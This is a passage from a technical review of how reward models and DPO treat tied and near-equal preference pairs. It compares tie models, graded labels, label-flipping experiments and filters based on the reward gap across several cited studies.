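The bias depends on the assumption that raters pick at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a rater who declares a tie still feels a difference, but one too small to report. If raters follow that small difference when forced to choose, A wins with probability σ(Δ), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted margin is unbiased.

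People may well use such impressions. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow reported that people who felt no difference between two pressures on a finger still guessed the heavier one more often than chance. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference also showed an overall preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness score, but this figure is compatible with random choices because the publishers kept only the three most similar of the three to five answers for each pair. If every rater had tossed a coin between the two "slightly better" answers, this rule would have produced an overall preference in 25% of pairs with three raters, 62.5% with four and all pairs with five.

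A direct test would be to show the same pairs to two groups of raters and let only one group declare ties. At a margin of 2 and ν = 3, the better response should win 88% of forced choices if raters who would have declared a tie follow a faint impression, and 83% if they choose at random. Several hundred forced choices on such pairs could be enough to distinguish the two rates.

### Four treatments of a declared tie

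When raters can declare ties, a developer can discard those pairs, pick a winner at random, train on a target of one half, or use a tie model. The effect on the margin depends on how the ties arose. For a true margin of 2 and the values of ν above, the fitted margins are:

| Treatment | Ties follow Rao–Kupper | Ties follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the tie | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Pick a winner at random | 1.61 | 1.00 |
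| Use a target of one half | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Use the matching tie model | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Use the other tie model | 3.23 | 1.26 |

Discarding ties is harmless under Davidson's model, because he built it so that ties don't affect the odds between the two winners. Under the Rao–Kupper model it stretches margins, since the remaining answers come from raters who felt a large difference. (What a network loses when whole groups of close pairs disappear is a separate matter.)

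Labeling a tied pair with a random winner gives the same margin on average as using a target of one half, but the two methods differ on any single pair. With a target of one half, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which matches the rater's judgment of a tie. With a random winner, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in that winner's favor, so training pushes the margin in that direction until labels on similar pairs push it back. The random label therefore adds noise and has no advantage over the target of one half.

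Using the wrong tie model can be worse than ignoring ties, though much of the difference is only a change in the scale of the margins. Under the Rao–Kupper model, for example, discarding ties turns margins of 1, 2 and 4 into 1.47, 2.80 and 5.05. Tuning β would undo most of this increase. Given enough data, none of the ways of handling ties changes which response scores higher.

Ties make it harder to reach a stable ranking. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings of models needed many comparisons when a large share ended in draws. In a text-generation dataset where the researchers inserted artificial ties, the rankings still had a correlation of 0.8 when up to half of the outcomes were tied.

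*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared discarding ties with giving them a target of one half, and found little difference. The study trained networks to predict what happens after each move in small puzzles and mazes. A program that had the right answer compared pairs of predictions and declared a tie only when both were equally wrong. Across three environments and two training methods, neither treatment of ties was consistently better, and most differences were within the confidence intervals. The largest relative difference was in the box-pushing game Sokoban, where including ties lowered one method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the other's from 0.078 to 0.085. This is weak evidence about human ties, because people may also declare a tie when they are unsure or when the predictions differ in quality.

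### How much the correction helps

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a method to remove the bias from existing forced-choice data. As they describe it, the method solves their formula for the true margin during training and puts that larger margin into the Bradley–Terry loss. This appears to correct in the wrong direction. Training moves the margin in the loss towards the log-odds of the labels, so if the method enlarges the model's margin first, the model learns a smaller margin than it would under the ordinary loss. With ν = 5 and random choices on ties, a true margin of 2 is learned as 1.30 under the ordinary loss and 0.78 under the corrected one. Using the formula to shrink the model's margin instead of enlarging it would recover 2.

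The method nevertheless raised a very small model's test accuracy on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained this way won 55.8% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO with Llama 3 as judge, and 53.7% with Qwen2. Neither result shows that the margins were right, because accuracy and win rates can improve for other reasons.

The value ν = 5, which gave the best accuracy, is also hard to reconcile with the other data in the paper. It implies that raters call a tie on two thirds of exactly equal pairs and on 38% of pairs with a margin of 2. When Liu, Ge and Zhu asked the same two language models to identify ties among the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 found 847 (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 found 3,553 (about 2.2%). The researchers say the lack of ties from human raters is the main limitation of their work.

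They then trained on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The tie-aware version of DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties grew, and won well over half of the comparisons when all the pairs were ties. When every pair is a tie, a tie-aware loss pulls every margin towards zero, so it changes the model very little. The result suggests that ordinary DPO damaged the model by training it to prefer one of two equal responses.

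### Chen and colleagues' experiments

Chen and colleagues tested tie-aware DPO on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. They used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO needs a winner even for tied pairs, so they labeled the higher-scoring translation the winner.

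The summarization data contained human choices but no scores. The researchers trained a DPO model on all of it, then, for each prompt, labelled the pair with the smallest reward margin as a tie. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened results on both translation tasks and on summarization. Training on clear pairs alone produced better output at nearly every distance from the reference model. The tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence (how much the two models' output probabilities differ). When raters split evenly on a pair, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses, so training on tied pairs discourages the model from changing those odds.

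The tie-aware versions, DPO-RK and DPO-D, avoided this loss. With tied pairs included, they performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the reference model. At a given distance from the reference model, they performed better.

Their margins on new Chinese–English pairs were also more sensible. These are the averages and standard deviations at β = 0.1:

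| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, with tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, with tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, with tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The margins in the first row average 0.7, but their standard deviation is 13. Ordinary DPO therefore gave most tied pairs a huge margin in one direction or the other, treating nearly equal translations as obvious wins. The Rao–Kupper version kept tied pairs closest to zero, probably because its tie loss pulls three times as hard as DPO-D's near a margin of zero.

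Chen and colleagues also used the models to classify held-out pairs as clear or tied. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, a tie is the most likely outcome when the margin is below 0.85. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones, while DPO-RK correctly classified 75% and 72%. Under Davidson's rule, where the cut-off is 1.39, DPO-D correctly classified 80% and 68%.

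The researchers identified these ties using BLEURT scores for translations and a model's own margins for summaries, not human judgments. Two translations with the same score may contain different mistakes that a bilingual reader would care about. At least for translation, the contrast between clear and tied pairs was also sharper than in ordinary data, because the clear pairs were the extremes of 32 samples and the tied pairs were the closest match. Human ties would include more borderline cases, and different raters would draw the line in different places. The researchers also fixed ν in advance, but a developer could estimate it from a dataset with human ties.

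### From ties to graded answers

A tie option is the simplest graded scale. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each answer into a number, z, between 0 and 1. A win for A is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. The reward model then trains on

$$-z\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is the ordinary loss with a soft target, and for a tie it is the same as the one-half treatment above. The theory assumes that the average answer equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% prefer A, for example, 60% of the answers could be wins for A and 40% ties. Under this assumption, graded answers give the same expected loss as yes-or-no labels, but the loss varies less. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that using graded answers in this way never increases a model's capacity to fit random noise in the training set (its Rademacher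 complexity) and may reduce it.

Real tie answers may not satisfy the assumption. Suppose raters follow the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, and 80% would pick A on a faint impression if forced to choose. When ties are allowed, 57% pick A, 8% pick B and 35% call it a tie. If a tie counts as half, the average answer is 0.75 instead of 0.80, so the reward model learns a smaller margin.

To keep the average right, the researchers suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Raters must then predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. The instruction also conflates how strong a preference is with how many people share it. If two responses differ only by a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, but only slightly. Under the new instruction, the right answer is "better", but most raters would naturally say "slightly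 better".

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the method on labels drawn from a strong reward model, so the assumption held by design. A small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, rose from 76.7% with yes-or-no labels to 80.2% with a tie option and 81.0% with five levels. Training on the exact probabilities gave 81.9%.

They also varied the share of ties while keeping the number of pairs at 32,768. The loss in this table compares each model's predictions with the strong model's probabilities:

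| Share of ties | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Gemma | Loss, Llama | Loss, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The researchers conclude that including some ties improves reward learning. The gain is mostly in calibration, since benchmark accuracy hardly changed until every pair was a tie. Gemma's loss of 6.48 when trained without ties means that it made extremely confident predictions where the strong model's were uncertain. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties removed most of that overconfidence.

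### Margins, weights and learned boundaries

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used preference strength in two other ways, both based on a score m of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The Margin version, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, subtracts m from the reward margin Δ and trains on −log σ(Δ − m). The Scaled version multiplies the ordinary loss by m, as if a "much better" label occurred three times in the data.

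When the researchers started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the ordinary and Margin versions both scored 91.5% on RewardBench, and the Scaled version scored 92.7%. When they started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary version scored 92.7%, the Margin version 93.0% and the Scaled version 93.7%.

Both versions change what the reward margin means. Suppose 73 raters choose A with an average strength of 2, and 27 choose B with a strength of 1. The Scaled version fits a margin of ln(146/27), or 1.69, while the ordinary loss fits 1. The Scaled margin no longer predicts how many raters will choose A, though it may be a reasonable summary of how they feel.

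The Margin version has the same form as a Rao–Kupper win with m as the threshold. Chen and colleagues note that DPO with a fixed margin is the same as DPO-RK without the ties. Leaving out the ties distorts the margins because the remaining probabilities no longer add up to one. With m = 1 on every label and ordinary Bradley–Terry raters, for example, a true margin of 1 becomes 1.65. Khorasani and colleagues, who combine such margins with a noise scale for each prompt, acknowledge that their loss is not the probability of the recorded answer and that a full model of graded answers would need boundaries between the categories and a rule for ties.

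*Beyond Binary Preferences* places these boundaries along the scale of reward margins, with a middle band for "equal or unsure", and learns their positions together with the rewards. With a single boundary on each side of zero, this is exactly the Rao–Kupper model. Liu, Pan and colleagues objected that tie models need extra settings for every added level. This method answers that objection by learning those settings from the training data. The learned boundaries need a penalty on their size. Otherwise, a model that sorts every training pair correctly could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by scaling up the rewards and boundaries together.

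The benchmark results were mixed. The best version of the framework, which places the boundaries symmetrically around zero, came first in 7 of 12 comparisons with the Margin, Scaled and soft-label methods and two other versions. It was clearly better than the older methods at predicting the strength of a preference. On held-out data, it came within one level of the recorded strength 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best older method after the researchers fitted boundaries to that method's rewards.

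The paper also reports that when the new model ranked a benchmark pair wrongly, its average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, where mistakes with larger margins do more harm. But the penalty on the boundaries also limits the scale of the rewards, so some of the drop may come from smaller margins on all pairs.

The HelpSteer datasets used in these tests can't show how well the middle band captures ties, because their raters could not choose zero. A zero appears only when the publishers average split votes, so a band fitted to those zeros reflects disagreement between raters who each named a winner.

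### Testing reward models on equal answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a Ties section that tests reward models on 102 prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The score depends on whether every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers.

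A model that does well on other tasks does not necessarily treat equal answers alike. Among the leading models in the paper, scores on this section ranged from 67% to 91%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest overall score but got 81% on this section, and a smaller model from the same series got 67%.

The test compares gaps only with each other, so a reward model could put "red" 3 points above "green" and still pass if every wrong answer were far enough below both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 3-point margin implies that 95% of people would prefer "red". Reinforcement learning on those rewards would push a language model towards always answering "red".

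Some later work leaves out the Ties section. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, dropped it because it didn't fit an evaluation in which a judge picks one winner from four responses. A benchmark score without this section doesn't measure how a model handles equal answers.

### What else a tie can mean

So far, a tie has meant that a rater saw two responses of about equal quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied what ties mean in chatbot arenas, where users compare two anonymous models and the results update the models' ratings. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons in their three datasets were draws. Standard rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, so they move the models' ratings closer together.

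When the researchers ignored draws in the rating updates, predictions of later results improved by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though those results included draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often they drew.

This is a good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, but it is compatible with a perception threshold. A strong and a weak model may both answer an easy question correctly, so the margin between their responses is small even though the models differ widely. Reward model training depends on the margin between the responses.

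A tie can also mean that both responses are bad. The margin is still near zero, so a comparison loss treats two terrible answers like two excellent ones. This gives the correct margin but ignores what the rater knows about quality. HelpSteer2-Preference kept "Neither response is valid" as a separate answer but then excluded those ratings. A developer could instead use them as evidence that both rewards are low, much as the anchor labels described earlier link rewards to fixed levels of quality.

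"I can't tell" should be treated differently from a tie. If a rater calls two proofs equal because they can't follow the mathematics, a target of one half would teach the reward model that correctness doesn't matter. It is better to discard that answer or pass the pair to an expert. Llama 2's lowest category, "negligibly better / unsure", made this impossible because it didn't distinguish responses of nearly equal quality from raters who were unsure.

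Finally, a tie can be the easiest way to finish a task. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues made raters pick a winner partly for this reason, but a rater who isn't paying attention can pick one just as quickly. Those careless picks are harder to spot than a long run of ties.

Judges differ greatly in how often they declare ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 13,952 comparisons of written arguments, in which people chose ties less often than they chose either argument. Mistral-7B, a small language model, declared ties in up to 92% of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models that had declared the most ties did so less often and tended to favour one of the two arguments. The arguments hadn't changed, so most of those ties can't have been due to the arguments themselves.

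A developer can allow for this by fitting a separate threshold for each rater, provided that each rater judges many pairs. Obvious pairs help here, as they do with label errors, because a rater with a high threshold will declare many ties on close pairs but few on obvious ones, while a rater who isn't reading will declare ties on both.

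## What training on near-equal pairs does

The usefulness of a label on a close call depends on what a developer wants to learn. Fisher information measures how much one label narrows down an estimate of the reward margin, the difference in reward between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater picks the better response. It is 0.25 on an exact tie and only 0.018 at a margin of 4, so labels on close calls narrow the estimate most. But if 55% of raters prefer one response, a majority vote needs roughly 400 labels to pick that response reliably.

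| Reward margin Δ | Raters who pick the better response | Fisher information per label | Labels to estimate the margin to within 0.5 | Labels for a majority vote to be right about 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 62 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 78 | 17 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 146 | 5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 870 | 1 |

Identifying the better response requires estimating the margin with an error smaller than the margin. On a close call, 400 labels give an estimate accurate to about 0.2 either way. That is precise, but barely enough to rule out zero when the true margin is 0.2. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. At a margin of 4, one label nearly always identifies the better response, but a few hundred labels hardly distinguish a margin of 4 from a margin of 5, because the worse response gets 1.8% of the labels at 4 and 0.7% at 5.

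A reward model doesn't learn each margin separately. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the last layer of the network as a weighted sum of features φ, and show that one comparison adds this much information about the weights:

$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_A-\phi_B)(\phi_A-\phi_B)^{\top}$$

If two responses differ in only one feature, the information a label provides is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), where Δ is the reward margin and p is the probability that raters prefer the first response. This peaks at a margin of 2.4, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 contributes about 2% as much as a pair at the peak. But two responses can also have equal rewards because large differences cancel, as when one is more accurate and the other much easier to read. A label on such a pair is very informative about how raters trade accuracy against readability. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of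 choosing which pairs to label, and two methods from classical experimental design did best. The main one uses this formula, so it favours pairs with both uncertain outcomes and different features.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse how the choice of comparisons affects accuracy. A reward model orders a test pair correctly whenever its error is smaller than the true margin. For any cut-off k, this leads to the bound

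$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta|\ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}$$

where C shrinks as the dataset grows and λ is the connectivity. Connectivity is low if two reward functions could agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still disagree about the test responses.

The researchers recommend collecting data with large margins and high connectivity. But the bound uses the margins of the test pairs, so it doesn't imply that dropping close training pairs helps. In the experiment on margins, they spaced the true rewards more evenly, which no filter can do. In another experiment, they drew the rejected responses almost entirely from the worst responses or from the best, and both extremes lowered connectivity and accuracy. Under their formula, the preferred responses then come from the same narrow group, so most responses hardly ever appear in a comparison. This result is evidence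 for broad coverage, but it doesn't show whether training on close calls helps or hurts.

Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The dataset of Reddit reply comparisons had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity. The model trained on it reached 78% accuracy, compared with 74% for HH-RLHF and 75% for a safety dataset. Training on UltraFeedback's own data gave 82%.

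### Even splits that hide a difference

Raters may also split evenly because they missed a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls such a pair "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close". A fluent answer with a subtle error is a typical case. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a label equal the margin a careful reader would see times the rater's attention, plus a term for habits and defaults.

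If a careful reader would see a margin of 2 but raters' attention is 0.1, only 55% of raters pick the better response, so the pair looks like a close call. A majority vote then needs 400 labels instead of 5, and a developer who discards the pair loses a real difference between the responses. Giving raters more time or better tools would fix this at lower cost than collecting more labels of the same kind.

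Uneven attention can also distort the ranking of other responses. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A wins both its comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs ranks B above A. B's wide win over C raises B's reward more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Xing shows that this can happen even if the majority prefers the better response in every pair, and that preference labels alone can't separate reward from attention and defaults.

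### DPO on small-margin pairs

The best-known evidence that close calls do harm comes from DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty by the gap between language models' ratings of the two responses in each pair. About half of the gaps were below one point. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each level. Models trained on closer pairs had lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

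They suggest that the cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose β = 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 12. The margin rises by 1 and the loss falls, although the preferred response is now about seven times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to other responses that nobody compared, and these may be worse than both.

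Displacement can happen even if every label is right. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it occurs when the model represents the two responses similarly, because an update that lowers one then tends to lower the other. They measure this similarity with a score based on the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, helps counter displacement, but Razin and colleagues found that better data curation helped more. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because lowering both scores by the same amount changes nothing.

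Pang and colleagues first train with DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, from easiest to hardest. They then use supervised fine-tuning on the closest pairs, training the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignoring the rejected one. If the two responses are nearly equal, a wrong label does little harm in this step, because either response is reasonable to imitate. Their method, MixDPO, is unrelated to the method of the same name that models variation in preference strength. By default, they count a pair as close if its rating gap is below 0.5, which gave 7,387 pairs.

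| Training of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on gaps below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on gaps below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on gaps below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning on every preferred response | 0.3% | 1.7% |

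The method also had the best AlpacaEval scores with Mistral-7B, at 7.7% and 6.7%, against 5.1% and 4.7% for DPO. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the Llama model won 16.6% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO won 20.4%.

The threshold matters a great deal, because fine-tuning on all the preferred responses made the model worse than doing nothing. These responses are therefore not good training examples in general. Part of the gain from the default threshold may come from shorter answers. Fine-tuning on the close pairs, rather than discarding them, clearly improved the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one, and Pang and colleagues say it counteracts a tendency towards overly long responses.

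A robustness test provides better evidence that the closest pairs need different treatment. The researchers moved the closest tenth of the pairs into the DPO stage and fine-tuned on the next-closest tenth instead. The two win rates fell to 8.7% and 30.3%, although each stage had as many pairs as before. The test doesn't show whether the drop came from using DPO on the closest pairs or from no longer fine-tuning on them, since both changed at once.

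Likelihood displacement is at best a partial explanation. It affects responses that the model represents similarly, and responses of equal quality need not be similar. In UltraFeedback, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to have larger distances between their text embeddings. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is the cause, but it would make sense if two good answers often take different approaches. They also tried several remedies for displacement, and all did worse than ordinary DPO. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most similar hidden embeddings gave 8.1% and 13.9%, and adding a fine-tuning term to the loss gave 4.3% and 8.5%.

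DPO on pairs with identical ratings also had mixed effects. After training on 2,000 such pairs, Llama's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses in each pair were good, and to 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% with good pairs and 1.9% with bad pairs. The labels on these pairs are arbitrary, but DPO still trains the model to favor the response labeled as better.

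### Filters based on the reward gap

If DPO were the only problem, dropping close pairs would not help a separate reward model. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, found that it can. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the training pairs by the absolute gap between the two scores, and retrained on those with the largest gaps. They then used the new reward model for reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's preferred responses:

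| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and report the best result for each method, which biases the comparison with the full data in favor of both kinds of subset. The best filtered sets contained 40–60% of the pairs. Filtering also helped DPO, raising its win rate from 66.8% with the full dataset to 73.6%.

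The reward models' accuracy on held-out labels hardly changed, but the average probability they gave to the recorded label (their "calibrated accuracy") rose. The models therefore became more confident but hardly better at ordering responses. This may help reinforcement learning by providing a stronger signal, but a developer could get some of the same effect by rescaling the rewards.

The filter also removes mislabeled pairs, not just close calls. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest gaps instead, the reward models' accuracy dropped below 50%. Random labels would give about 50%, so most of these labels must be wrong. In a sample of pairs, GPT-4 also disagreed with more than half of the original labels in the fifth with the smallest gaps, but agreed with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

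A likely reason is that the model had trained on the labels it was ranking. Suppose many pairs have a true margin of 1, and training on a label moves the estimated margin by 0.8 towards that label. Pairs with a majority label end up at 1.8 and pairs with a minority label at 0.2. A filter on small estimated margins would then remove the pairs with minority labels as close calls, whether or not those labels were errors.

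*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) filters pairs by predicted probability. It trains a language model on responses that the model generates during training. It sends some prompts to an oracle for labels and labels the rest with an ensemble of 20 reward models. For each pair, it computes the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, which is highest (0.69) when they all predict an even split. It discards pairs whose average entropy is above 0.6. For a single prediction, entropy above 0.6 corresponds to a probability between 29% and 71%, or a margin below about 0.9.

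AERO's filter has little effect. Without it, a small Llama model's win rate followed almost the same curve during training, though AERO was slightly ahead in the second half and trained on about 5.5% fewer pairs. AERO needs fewer oracle labels mainly because it requests them only for prompts on which the ensemble members choose different responses.

Singhal and colleagues call the discarded pairs "intrinsically ambiguous", but their oracle is a fixed reward model that always prefers the response with the higher score. It has no close calls in the Bradley–Terry sense and makes no label errors, so the small gain can't come from removing noisy labels. The ensemble's predictions are also a poor measure of ambiguity early on. The filter discarded the most pairs just after the researchers switched it on, when the ensemble had seen few labels and many of its predictions were still near one half.

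### Experiments that flip labels

To study noisy pairs, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* deliberately flipped labels in four datasets and tested reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. A model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would be at 55%, not far above chance. The paper therefore overstates its result when it reports that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

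The models' predicted probabilities changed more consistently, moving towards one half as the flip rate rose, as the flip model predicts. With 30% of labels flipped, a network that matches the label shares would shrink a margin of 1 to 0.37 and a margin of 4 to 0.81. The better response still gets most of the labels at any flip rate below 50%, so with enough data the order stays the same. But on close calls, a flip rate of 30% leaves each label with only 16% of its Fisher information, so a developer would need about six times as many labels to compensate.

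Flipping labels improved calibration in one case, UltraFeedback, because the original model was overconfident. With 30% of labels flipped, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards one half faster than most, which the researchers took as a sign that the original labels were noisier. A dataset with more close calls would show the same pattern.

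Wu, whose human study tested whether people notice a swapped choice, also flipped labels in HH-RLHF. The average reward margin on test pairs halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma (2 billion). DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the drop in margin.

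If a network matches the label shares, a flip rate of about 10% would halve a margin of 4, and a flip rate of 25% would halve a very small margin. DeBERTa's result falls within this range, but Gemma's doesn't. Either Gemma's margins don't simply follow the label shares, or Wu's curve, which passes through only five flip rates, doesn't locate the halfway point well.

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels according to their margins and counted how many test pairs changed order compared with the model trained on the original labels. These are the results for DeBERTa:

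| Labels flipped | Test pairs that changed order |
|---|---|
| Random 30% | 20% |
| 30% with the highest margins | 23% |
| 30% with the lowest margins | 40% |
| Random 50% | 44% |

Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than errors on clear ones, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite. If raters split evenly on a group of pairs, reversing all their labels leaves an even split. At a margin of 0.2, reversal lowers the share of labels favoring the better response from 55% to 45%, but at a margin of 4 it lowers that share from 98% to 2%.

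The appendix doesn't resolve the conflict. It describes the groups only as the highest-margin and lowest-margin 30%, without naming the model used to compute the margins or stating whether a margin is negative when that model scores the rejected response higher. If it is, the lowest group consists mostly of pairs where the model disagrees with the label, and reversing the labels in a similar group from HH-RLHF improved Wang and colleagues' reward models. If Wu used absolute margins, the lowest group should contain many close calls, where reversing the labels does little harm. Reversal might help if that group also contained as many misleading labels as the small-gap group in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

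Neither definition explains the result. The result would fit the theory if the two conditions had been switched by accident, but nothing in the paper shows that they were. Before a developer could rely on the result, someone would need to repeat the experiment with absolute margins from a model that had not seen the labels.

### Reasons for removing a pair

A developer might remove a close call because its label is probably wrong, because it is uninformative for the task, or because the training loss handles it badly. These problems need different remedies.

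The experiments give little support for treating close calls as probable errors. Lin and colleagues' filter probably removed some errors, but it would also have removed honest minority labels. It also kept the labels most likely to be errors, which are those that disagreed most strongly with the model.

Removing uninformative pairs is reasonable if the developer only needs the reward model to rank responses correctly and has a limited budget. AERO's filter reduced the number of training pairs with no apparent harm to the results. But close calls also keep the reward scale from growing too large, so removing them can make a reward model overconfident. Pairs whose responses differ in many ways are worth keeping even when their rewards are equal.

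The best-supported explanation is that the loss handles close calls badly. Pang and colleagues got better results by changing the loss on the closest pairs, and the tie-aware versions of DPO could use tied pairs that made ordinary DPO worse. Likelihood displacement can't be the whole problem, because Lin and colleagues' filter also improved standalone reward models. Those models also push the two responses' scores apart when a close pair has only one label. Using several labels or a target near one half would prevent this without discarding the pair.
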